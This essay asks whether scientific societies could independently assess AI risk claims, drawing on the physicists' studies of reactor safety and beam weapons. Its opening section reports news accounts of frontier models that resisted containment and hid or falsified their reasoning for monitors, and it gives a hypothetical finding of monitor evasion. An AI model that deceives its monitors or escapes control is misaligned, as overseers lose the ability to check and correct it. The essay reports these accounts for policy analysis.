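# Scientific societies as independent assessors of AI capability and risk claims

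## What would it mean for a scientific society to assess an AI risk claim?

A scientific society is a membership body of researchers or professionals in one field, such as the American Physical Society (APS) or the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Most societies exist mainly to run meetings and publish journals. In 1973 the APS also began to organise studies of technical questions that bore on public policy. In these studies, a group of experts examines a disputed question, often for a year or more, and publishes its answer. Two of the best known concerned the safety of nuclear reactors and the use of lasers and particle beams against missiles. In both cases the government relied on technical claims from agencies that had a stake in the programmes.

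AI companies are now in a similar position. They make the strongest claims about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and hold most of the evidence for those claims.

### The disputed claims

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements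 that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

These sources made two kinds of claim. A capability claim is about what a system can do now or will be able to do by some date. A risk claim is about how likely or how severe the harm from a system is, and it usually rests on capability claims plus assumptions about use and safeguards. Outsiders can check some of the capability claims. As Mills notes, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model. But to judge the containment tests, outsiders would need to know how the companies ran them and how often the models failed, and the companies hold those records.

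Companies also make reassuring claims. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The same week, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) shows that outsiders learned of that model from what Anthropic chose to publish.

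Anthropic and OpenAI both have reasons to shape what the public believes. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own oversight, with share listings and the US midterm elections approaching. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September to sound the alarm, denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt", and *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quoted a senior colleague who agreed. The companies' motives don't determine whether their claims are true, but they give outsiders a reason to want someone else to examine the evidence.

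The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI very differently. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They see a speed limit at every stage, as researchers invent methods, firms build products from them, and people and organisations adopt those products. Electric dynamos, for example, barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

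The essay also gives a reason to distrust tests that developers run on their own products. The health software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data included part of the answer.

In the latest version of this view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that the pace of its effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they want defences that do not rely only on making models well behaved. They also propose to test claims about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In their first trials, expert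 reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. That result could be out of date within months, so they plan to repeat the trials with newer models. An outside group can run such trials only on models it can access.

The two camps differ more over where the danger lies than over what the models can do. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place both benefits and risks mainly in deployment, when people put a model to use. The staff Mills describes fear unreleased models, and she attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, to such models. Her account counts against the idea that risk begins at release, but it does not show that society would be unable to absorb or contain the harm. The claim that society could do so is the larger part of the "normal technology" argument, and it is much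 harder for any technical panel to test.

Officials have to make decisions in the meantime, sometimes based on claims that no independent party has examined. In one case, dozens of scientists asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to retract a statement about AI's capabilities. They also asked the Commission to get independent scientific advice on the industry's claims, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

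### Who could give that advice

An assessment must set out the evidence and reasoning behind its conclusions, whereas an open letter need only record what its signatories believe. Several kinds of organisation produce assessments, and these differ most in who controls the work. The arrangements below are typical, but some assessments may be run differently.

| Body | Who sets the question | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
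|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific society | The society's own panel and council | Mostly outside sponsors | The society's council |
| National academy | Often a government sponsor, together with the academy | Often the sponsor | The academy |
| Government advisory panel | The government | The government | Usually the government |
| Commercial auditor | The auditor and the company, by contract | Usually the company | Depends on the contract |
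| Advocacy group | The group | Its donors | The group |

A national academy is a body of elected scientists that advises government, often at government expense. It usually writes a report because an official asked for one. A scientific society can investigate a question that no official wants raised, but officials may then not want to read its report.

Politicians choose the members of the government panels that advise them. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has already dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as fearmongering, ABC News reported. Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax. If that council found that the risks were small, it would persuade few of the people who worry about them.

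Auditors come closest to the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor examines one company at a time and has to repeat the work, whereas a society study answers a field-wide question once. The weak point of auditing at present is developers' control over the process. Brundage and colleagues found that developers arrange access through private contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

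Advocacy groups can also do serious technical work. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a science policy organisation, finished an 18-month project on AI and global risk with the Future of Life Institute. The institute had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its involvement gives readers who opposed the pause an easy reason to discount the project, however careful the work was.

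AI research has no settled equivalent of the physicists' procedure. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among scientists. Bommasani knew of no established process for forming a consensus in AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, create one, while conceding that the conference depends extensively on industry funding. A society study falls short of a consensus. It synthesises evidence and may add its own calculations, but its conclusions are those of perhaps a dozen authors, and other members of the society are free to disagree.

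### How a society study works

The American Physical Society (1978) wrote rules for its studies that illustrate the usual sequence. A study starts with a proposal, which becomes its charter. The proposal states the goals, the cost, the likely sources of money, and why physicists should do the work under APS sponsorship. The society's Panel on Public Affairs considers it first, and then the Council, the governing body, authorises or rejects it. APS normally contributes only a little "seed-money".

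The panel then forms a study group of experts to investigate the question and write the report. It appoints a chair with the Council's approval and chooses the other members in consultation with the chair. A significant fraction of the members should be new to such studies, and people from other disciplines and likely users of the report should take part from the start.

The group then gathers evidence, typically from published work, briefings and its own calculations. A society cannot compel disclosure, so its experts work with what they can find and what the holders of the data agree to share. If the evidence includes classified material, the government may insist on a security review of the report before publication, as it did with the 1987 study of beam weapons.

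Meanwhile the Council appoints a review committee, separate from the authors, which follows the technical work, reviews the conclusions and verifies that the final report is sound. Under the rules, sponsors may discuss the scope at the start, but they may not review the draft, "or appear to review" it, before it reaches the Council. After that they can have a briefing ahead of the public, but they cannot block release.

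The Panel on Public Affairs and the review committee each advise the Council on whether to publish. When the Council authorises release, it attests that the study "meets high standards of objectivity" and addresses important policy issues. The Council bases this judgement on the integrity and competence of the people who did and checked the work, and does not redo the physics. The society then publishes the report with a short summary that can serve as a press release.

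Review practice has varied since, so reports can carry a society's name after quite different amounts of checking. For a time the panel could accept a report without Council review, according to the American Physical Society's *Reports & Studies*. Under the current procedure, described in the society's *Panel on Public Affairs Reports*, outside experts review each report, an editor manages the review, and the Council approves the result.

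The time a study takes has also varied. The reactor safety group that reported in 1975 needed about a year, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety*. The beam weapons study took almost three and a half years from authorisation to release, by the dates in Lubkin (1987), *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. An AI panel that took as long as the beam weapons study would describe models that their makers had long since replaced.

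### Findings and policy statements

Societies also issue policy statements, which readers easily confuse with studies. A study presents findings about the world along with the methods and reasoning behind them, and another expert can show those findings to be wrong. A policy statement sets out what the society thinks someone should do. The American Physical Society's one-sentence statement *Missile Defense Systems* (2022) recommends that assessments of missile defences be based on rigorous testing under realistic conditions and regular independent review, but it does not estimate whether any system works.

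For AI, a finding might be that a model evaded its monitors in a certain share of trials. Whether the company should then stop training depends on how much risk people will accept and what they would give up to avoid it, and expertise in computing does not settle that.

In practice, assessing evidence and taking a position are hard to separate. Study groups make their own recommendations, and the panel that oversees American Physical Society (APS) reports also drafts the society's statements, according to the society's *Panel on Public Affairs*. APS minutes (2020) show that the physicist Fred Lamb proposed a missile defence study in the year when the society's only statement on the subject was due for review. The minutes describe the proposed study as "aligned with" that statement. Gathering evidence before revising a position is sensible, but a critic could take the phrase to mean that the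 society already knew which conclusion it wanted. An AI panel would face the same suspicion if its parent society had already supported or opposed a pause.

### Four questions for any study

Studies on subjects as different as reactors and language models can still be compared on independence, access, reception and impact.

Independence concerns who controlled a study and who paid for it. A sponsor can pay for a study without controlling it, as when the Atomic Energy Commission helped to finance the 1975 reactor study, although it had programmes of its own at stake. Independence depends mainly on whether a sponsor could choose the members, narrow the question, edit the text or stop publication. The members' own employers and public commitments also affect it.

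Access concerns what the study group could see. APS generally keeps its reports unclassified so that the public can debate them, and in exceptional cases it has some members with security clearance review secret material, according to its *Reports & Studies*. With AI the barrier is mostly commercial. Panellists told the Computing Community Consortium, a group of US computing researchers, that the proprietary queries, responses and infrastructure behind large models hinder independent evaluation. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. In response, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

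A report's reception, meaning how officials, companies, legislators, experts and the press respond to it, is weak evidence of its quality by itself. After the beam weapons study came out, Gwynne observed in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that people almost inevitably interpret every action connected with such a report politically.

Impact is a change in a decision, budget, rule or research programme that someone can trace to the report. Press coverage is not a reliable sign of it. Tracing such a change is difficult. In *Reports & Studies*, APS credits two of its nuclear reports with leading to new federal programmes. It may well be right, but it is judging its own work, and a programme that followed a report might be one the agency was already planning. The 1978 rules make this more likely, since they count a prospective user's willingness to pay in a proposal's favour, and an agency is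 most willing to pay for advice on something it already wants to do.

Overlapping events also make a study's effect on policy hard to isolate. Suppose a society had published a study of AI control in September 2026. That month, Coxon resigned, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing, the UN Security Council met on AI, and the Hinton letter appeared. If a government had then introduced mandatory testing, any of these events, or the incidents that prompted them, could have been the cause. Better evidence would be an official document that cites the study as a reason, or a budget change matching a recommendation that nobody else had made. Government plans that predate the study also help, because they show what the government would probably have done anyway. Decisions not to act are the hardest effects to detect, since an agency that drops a project may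 never write down why.

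## What did physicists' reactor safety studies find and change?

The APS published studies of nuclear reactor safety in 1975 and 1985. Both concerned light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant and supply nearly all US nuclear power. In 1978, a government panel reviewed the official estimate of reactor risk, and the regulator then withdrew its endorsement of the estimate's summary. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired both the 1975 study and the 1978 panel, so it is easy to mistake the panel's review for the society's work.

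### The search for an accident probability

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its 1957 report WASH-740, prepared by Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. A mid-1960s update put the worst case higher, at perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had become larger. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

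The agency insisted that such accidents were extremely unlikely, but nobody could say how unlikely. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021), the historian of the US nuclear regulator, describes early attempts to estimate the odds. One contractor estimated that a major accident might happen as often as once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion, and the AEC's staff judged the figures useless. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

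In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a better estimate of reactor accident risk. His team of nearly 60 people spent three years and $3 million on the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Rasmussen warned at the start that the result would be imprecise. The AEC's general manager still hoped it would supersede WASH-740, and Commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing reactor accidents with everyday risks such as flying. That section became the executive summary, which later drew some of the heaviest criticism.

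### Event trees and fault trees

WASH-1400 combined two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in 1962 for the US missile programme and illustrated it with a household water heater, in a diagram that Wellock reproduces. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to open and the burner also keeps heating. The burner keeps heating if the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve fails. If A is the probability that the relief valve fails, and B, C and D are the probabilities for the other three parts, the probability of a burst is

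F = A × (B + C + D)

Analysts multiply the probabilities of causes that must occur together and add the probabilities of alternative causes. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the relief valve sticks one time in 1,000 when the tank needs it, and that each of the other parts fails in one year out of 100. The burner then runs out of control in about 3 years out of 100, and the tank bursts in about 3 out of 100,000.

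An event tree works forwards from an initial mishap to its possible consequences. Suppose a large pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. At the first branch, the emergency cooling works or fails, with a probability of failure, say 1 in 100, that comes from a fault tree for the cooling system. At the next branch, the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, holds or leaks, with perhaps a 1 in 10 chance of a leak. The worst path then has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million per year of reactor operation. Rasmussen's team worked through many such sequences for two actual reactors, added up the probabilities of those that ended in a melted core, and applied the results to a fleet of 100 reactors.

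This multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose that in one of every 100 cases of overheating in the water heater, the cause of the overheating, such as scale from hard water, also jams the relief valve. The tank is then about eleven times as likely to burst. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can matter more than the reliability of any single part. The sum also leaves out every sequence that nobody thought of. Some reactor parts have failed so rarely that estimates of their failure rates are largely guesswork.

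### The 1975 study

The physicist Frank von Hippel organised the APS study during a year's fellowship at the National Academy of Sciences, he recalls in an interview (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021, *Citizen Scientist*). The group began with a month at Los Alamos in August 1974. The AEC happened to release the draft of WASH-1400 that summer.

The twelve members worked part-time for a year. They came from universities, national laboratories and companies such as IBM and Xerox. None worked for a reactor manufacturer or an electric utility, though one was at Brookhaven, which belonged to the AEC. Three eminent physicists, Wolfgang Panofsky, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, reviewed the work. The National Science Foundation and the AEC shared the cost of the work, which helped to uncover a serious mistake in the AEC's own study.

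The group found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents, according to a summary of its conclusions in Physics Today. But its members also found no satisfactory way to quantify the main safety questions, and they thought a major accident would harm more people than experts had supposed. They therefore wanted a much larger research programme.

The reassuring findings rested partly on the record, since no commercial reactor had yet had a major release of radioactivity, and partly on a detailed look at the steel vessel that holds the core. The group thought a catastrophic rupture of this vessel was unlikely to be an important cause of accidents. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1975) pointed out that this might simply mean that other kinds of accident were likelier.

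Many of the doubts concerned the emergency core-cooling system, which floods the reactor with water if the normal coolant escapes. Without cooling, the fuel would melt from the heat of its own radioactive decay. The group expected the system to work in most circumstances, but no one had tested it in a full-size accident. The AEC planned to rely on the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, a small reactor in which engineers could stage a loss of coolant. LOFT produced 55 megawatts of heat, one-sixtieth of the 3,300 megawatts produced by a typical large reactor.

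LOFT's designers tried to keep the ratio of water to power about the same as in a large reactor, and they made the fuel rods and the channels between them full width, so that an accident would unfold at roughly the right speed. But a small vessel has more wall per litre of water than a large one, so its hot metal affects the water more, and the pipes also resist the flow differently. The group concluded that LOFT could test how well engineers understood the separate processes and their interactions, but could not prove that the cooling would work in a full-size plant. Applying LOFT's results to one would require computer models that were years from completion, and LOFT would be the only source of full-system data for checking them. Boiling-water reactors, one of the two main designs, had no equivalent of LOFT. The group wanted the agencies to start planning much larger tests immediately,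 in case they proved necessary, and to look for cooling systems that would be easier to analyse.

The members did not have the resources to check WASH-1400's accident probabilities. They accepted that event trees and fault trees could show which parts of a reactor were weakest but, citing their experience with very low probabilities, had no confidence in the absolute values. Some errors do change absolute probabilities without changing how accident sequences rank. If an analyst thinks all valves are ten times more reliable than they are, two accident sequences that each depend on one valve keep their order, but both probabilities come out ten times too low. Still, in 1975 the group's distrust was a professional judgement, unsupported by a worked example from WASH-1400.

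### Why the physicists expected more cancers

The group could check the consequences of an accident, because that took far less computing. It looked at the draft's population dose, the sum of everyone's individual radiation doses, which gives a rough idea of how many extra cancers to expect. Von Hippel (1981) explains the method in *The emperor's new clothes—1981*. The AEC's computers had averaged over wind directions and types of weather, so a crude model ought to give about the same total. The physicists spread the population evenly over the land and assumed that radioactive material in the air thinned out with distance r from the reactor as

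e^(−ar) / r

The 1/r represents the sideways widening of the cloud as it drifts. The exponential represents the loss of material through decay and settling on the ground, and a sets the rate of that loss. The widening cloud also passes over more people, in proportion to r, which cancels the 1/r. The total is then proportional to the integral of e^(−ar), which is 1/a, and a physicist can work it out by hand.

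The AEC's totals were much too low because its draft assumed that the population dose would stop growing within a day of the release. The cloud also leaves caesium-137 on the ground. This isotope has a half-life of 30 years, and its radiation dominates the whole-body dose. If only radioactive decay removed the caesium, the first day would account for less than one ten-thousandth of the dose from the ground. Weathering would reduce the later doses, but to nowhere near zero. Evacuation and cleaning would not help much either, because the contaminated area would be so large.

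The physicists used the same releases and medical references as the draft, so the gap came from the doses they calculated, not from a more pessimistic view of radiation's health effects. Many of the additional cancers would occur among people living on land too lightly contaminated to meet the draft's evacuation threshold.

According to von Hippel, the WASH-1400 team was at first "exceedingly reluctant" to admit the error, but corrected it in the final version of October 1975, which calculated several hundred cancer deaths for each early death. Yet the best-known chart in the executive summary, which compared 100 reactors with meteorites and other hazards, hardly changed, because it counted only deaths within 60 days. Von Hippel says that the study's leaders refused even to add the word "early" to the label. With the cancers included, the curve for reactors would have been a hundred to a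 thousand times higher than the one for meteorites. *Final Nuclear Study* (1975), the Science News story on the final version, had "Risks Still Low" in its headline.

### Reception in 1975

The day after the APS group presented its report, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Mike McCormack held a briefing that drew 50 to 60 members of Congress and their staff, according to Physics Today's *Reactor study captures interest in diverse sectors*. By then Congress had broken up the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the AEC's other work. Jackson asked the heads of both agencies to respond to the report by stating who was responsible for each problem, what they were already doing, how much money they had requested for the next fiscal year, and what they intended to change because of the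 recommendations.

The group left the probabilities in WASH-1400 alone, but it recalculated the doses and asked for the whole analysis of consequences to be redone. Some critics of nuclear power took the group's report for an attack on WASH-1400. Physics Today called this incorrect because the group had not reviewed that study, which slightly overstated the case. Von Hippel later described the work as a peer review, to the extent that the group could manage one.

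Herbert Kouts, who directed the NRC's research, thought the report was responsible work that deserved very serious consideration. He also had a reason to like it, since it recommended more money for the kind of research he ran.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congress kept the argument over WASH-1400 going for three more years. Representative Morris Udall, whose subcommittee oversaw the NRC, held a hearing in June 1976 and published a critical report in January 1977. He explained on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he particularly disliked how people had used WASH-1400 to help pass a law limiting companies' liability for nuclear accidents.

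In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group under Lewis, choosing both past defenders and past critics of WASH-1400. The members included Kouts, as well as von Hippel and Robert Budnitz, who had also served on the APS study. This was a government review, since the NRC wrote the charter, picked the panel and received the report. Lewis stated, however, that the commissioners had never tried to influence it.

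In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supplied the worked example that the APS study had lacked. It concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. WASH-1400's authors needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. The figure for one rod was about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in 100 disables all of them, the figure is one in a million. The authors assumed that the truth lay between these and took the geometric mean, the square root of the product:

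√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

An ordinary average of the same two numbers gives about one in two million, 500 times higher. Nothing in the data favored the geometric mean. The panel wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

The panel preferred an estimate by NRC staff based on operating experience. During a test at a German reactor, operators had found the shutdown system out of order, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when needed is about 6 in 100,000, four to five times WASH-1400's figure.

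Other errors overstated the risk. Rasmussen's team gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise and often used the cautious assumptions that regulators favour. The panel could not tell whether the team's overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but it was sure that the stated margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. It also found the report "inscrutable" because reviewers could hardly follow a single calculation from beginning to end, which made outside checking very difficult.

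The operating record was too short to settle the matter. According to Wellock, the draft of WASH-1400 had put the probability of a serious accident at one in 17,000, and the largest commercial reactors had run for only some 300 reactor-years. Even if a reactor melted down once in every 100 years of operation, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no meltdown in that time. A clean record rules out only quite high failure rates, whether for reactors or in safety tests on AI models.

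The members disagreed about how far to trust calculations that went beyond experience. Some thought that sequences missing from WASH-1400 would raise the risk by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years had revealed hardly any warning signs that Rasmussen's team had overlooked. Von Hippel doubted that anyone could show that the chance of a meltdown in a system as complex as a reactor was far below the limit set by experience.

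Even so, the panel called the method sound and told the NRC to use it more. It complained that the agency had neglected the study's most useful result, a ranking of dangers. Rasmussen's team had found that much of the risk came from small leaks, routine disturbances and human error, but the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this.

On 19 January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. Von Hippel knew of no earlier case in which peer review had made a federal agency reverse itself so completely and publicly.

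The following week, guests on *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* interpreted this differently. Lewis said that reactors were no less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were". Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, said the claim of proven safety had been demolished. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, denied that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement and expected the same methods to show that nuclear power was safer than the alternatives.

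The statement had an effect inside the agency that the panel had not intended. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, an official recalls that the statement had a "chilling effect on the staff", whom the commissioners had just told to apply risk calculations with caution.

Two months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania mishandled a small loss of coolant, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had named both small coolant losses and operator error as major contributors to risk. Official inquiries after the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC was using it to license reactors, set requirements and choose research. The Lewis panel had recommended much the same in 1978, but the accident prompted the change.

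The APS group's forecast looks mixed in hindsight. The group saw no cause for short-range concern, and four years later an accident wrecked a reactor. But it had also warned that regulators' fixation on a few standard accidents might lead them to overlook others, and it had recommended better-designed controls and simulator training for accidents. The containment held, and the major release that the group feared most did not happen. According to Levi's *Radionuclide releases from severe accidents at nuclear power plants*, the reactor leaked only about one ten-millionth of its iodine.

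The corrected dose calculation in WASH-1400 is the change most clearly due to the 1975 APS study. Even this is not certain, because the study group reported hearing that substantial revisions were already under consideration, and its own questions may or may not have prompted them. The NRC's retreat in 1979 followed from the Lewis panel and Udall's pressure, though three of the panel's seven members had trained through the APS study, where the objection to absolute probabilities was first raised.

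### The 1985 study and its rivals

The tiny release at Three Mile Island raised a new question about whether regulators were overestimating the source term, which is the amount and kinds of radioactive material that would escape in a severe accident. Regulators used these estimates to decide where companies could build reactors and to require evacuation planning within ten miles of a plant. If accidents released far less than estimated, the rules might be stricter than they needed to be. The companies had an interest in the answer, especially at Shoreham on Long Island, where the ten-mile rule had become part of a fight over the plant.

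In 1983 the NRC asked the APS to review the science. According to the American Physical Society's *Radionuclide release from severe accidents at nuclear power plants*, the study group worked under contract to the agency and did not calculate how likely accidents were. Richard Wilson of Harvard led thirteen members. Seven worked at universities, and most of the others worked at, or had retired from, government laboratories and research institutes. One member, Fred Finlayson, had also served on the 1975 study.

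The group reported in February 1985 that many accidents would release much less radioactive material than WASH-1400 had predicted, for three main reasons. Tests and calculations suggested that containment buildings could withstand 2.5 to 4 times their design pressure, so a building that failed would probably do so only after tens of hours, by which time much of the airborne material would have settled. Iodine and caesium would mostly form compounds that dissolve in water or stick to surfaces, whereas Rasmussen's team had treated them as gases that escape easily. In some plants, the material would also have to pass through pools of water, beds of ice or other buildings on its way out.

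But the group refused to conclude that releases would always be small. In its most troubling scenario, the molten core burns through the steel vessel and attacks the concrete floor. Gases from the concrete bubble up through the melt and carry out elements such as lanthanum, which analysts had often assumed would stay in the melt. Even a small release of these elements would matter a great deal, because someone five miles downwind would receive the same dose from 0.1 per cent of the reactor's lanthanum as from 4 per cent of its iodine. Nobody understood the reactions with concrete well. The computer models were not much help, because different programs gave very different answers to the same problem, and so did different people using the same program.

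The American Nuclear Society, the professional society for nuclear scientists and engineers, had published its own report a few months earlier. William Stratton, who had retired from the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee, and the report included an analysis by Stone and Webster, an engineering company that designed nuclear plants. The committee listed the same three reasons for lower releases but went further, concluding that regulators had good grounds to cut WASH-1400's figures by more than a factor of ten, and in some cases by several powers of ten. A third study, funded by the nuclear industry, also predicted much lower releases and found no need for major changes to existing plants.

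The two societies had looked at basically the same evidence but differed over what to assume where it was incomplete. Stratton's committee thought that most analyses were already cautious enough to cover the gaps, so better data would generally lower the estimates. On the question of concrete, Stratton thought that earlier calculations had overestimated the core's temperature, and that other particles would capture much of the lanthanum anyway. Wilson's group wanted experiments first. The nuclear society's committee may have been more confident because its members knew reactors better, or because its field stood to gain from lower estimates, and its conclusions alone can't show which. An agency that had consulted only one of the societies would have had little idea how much the answer depended on that choice.

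The NRC's officials welcomed the APS report, which mostly matched their own views. Commissioner Fred Bernthal expected it to strengthen existing efforts to coordinate research, and noted that it largely supported what NRC staff had concluded in 1981 about one common type of reactor. Melvin Silberberg, who was preparing the agency's own assessment, agreed that nobody could yet generalise about releases. Another official, Robert Bernero, thought that the new science, applied cautiously, might still allow the ten-mile zone to be reduced to five or six miles. Since the NRC, the study's client, was already leaning the same way, it is hard to find a decision that the study changed. Levi suggested only that it may have slowed the movement towards lower estimates.

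## What happened when physicists assessed beam weapons with classified access?

In February 1985, an APS study group met for the first time to assess directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams that might destroy nuclear missiles in flight. No such weapon existed, and much of the research was secret.

In a television speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars, and physicists disagreed in public about whether it could work. In November 1983 the APS Council authorised a study, hoping that the government would let the authors see classified information.

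The Pentagon liked the idea. According to *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, wrote that an impartial study could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims". He seems to have expected physicists to support those aims once they saw the evidence. By June 1985 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, and the head of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, had also promised to cooperate.

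Keyworth also offered to try to arrange federal money, but the study went ahead without any. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation each gave $200,000, and the APS paid the rest. Both reactor studies had depended on money from agencies with a stake in the results, so this funding posed less of a conflict of interest.

The study group had fifteen members, an executive officer and a principal consultant. Its co-chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on laser spectroscopy, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Two members worked at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and others came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the US Military Academy. Physics Today's *APS Star Wars study given prominent coverage in US press* quoted a Boston Globe reporter who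 called the study the first assessment of SDI by scientists with no apparent political stance on the arms race. George Pake of Xerox led the six-member review committee, which included Wolfgang Panofsky, a reviewer of the 1975 reactor study, and Michael May of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

Government agencies, laboratories and contractors briefed the group and showed it classified material. A subcommittee reviewed progress on the X-ray laser, which draws its power from a nuclear explosion. After the study, Pake told the APS Council that no existing secret information would invalidate the basic conclusions. Officials often tell outside critics that seeing the secret evidence would change the critics' minds, but they could not say that to this group.

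### Seven months of security review

In return for access, the group had to let the government check its report for classified information. On 25 September 1986 it sent SDIO more than 800 double-spaced pages, which its members believed were unclassified. In December SDIO replied that it considered roughly half of the text classified.

Just before Christmas, the group and SDIO officials went through the report paragraph by paragraph. Members then rewrote the offending passages, in many cases substituting their own calculations or references to published work. In late January an SDIO official said the report would probably come out in a couple of weeks. Instead, it went to lawyers and classification officials at SDIO, the State Department, the Department of Energy, the three military services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

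The version Patel got back on 21 March was missing passages the group and its reviewers considered crucial, and they refused to accept it. Patel negotiated the return of some of the material and made a few last changes on 10 April, and the APS released the report on 23 April. Pake's committee acknowledged "small but significant deletions". The deletions mostly concerned countermeasures, the steps the Soviet Union might take to defeat a defence.

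These events look as much like slow bureaucracy as like suppression. One member of the group thought that few officials wanted to read an 800-page report, and said that some SDIO staff had pushed hard to get it out. But the review's delay made it easier to call the report out of date, and its cuts removed details readers needed to judge how well a defence would survive an attack.

The rewriting may also have hidden the evidence that had persuaded the group. Two critics from the weapons laboratories, Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, later mocked a published article on X-ray lasers that the group had cited. They said every member who had attended the secret briefings knew it was badly wrong. Readers had no way of knowing whether the group had cited the article only because it could not cite the briefings.

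Private funding did not prevent any of this, because the government's power over the text came from its control of the classified information. A company could have similar power over an AI panel that had not settled its publication rights beforehand.

### How bright would the beam have to be?

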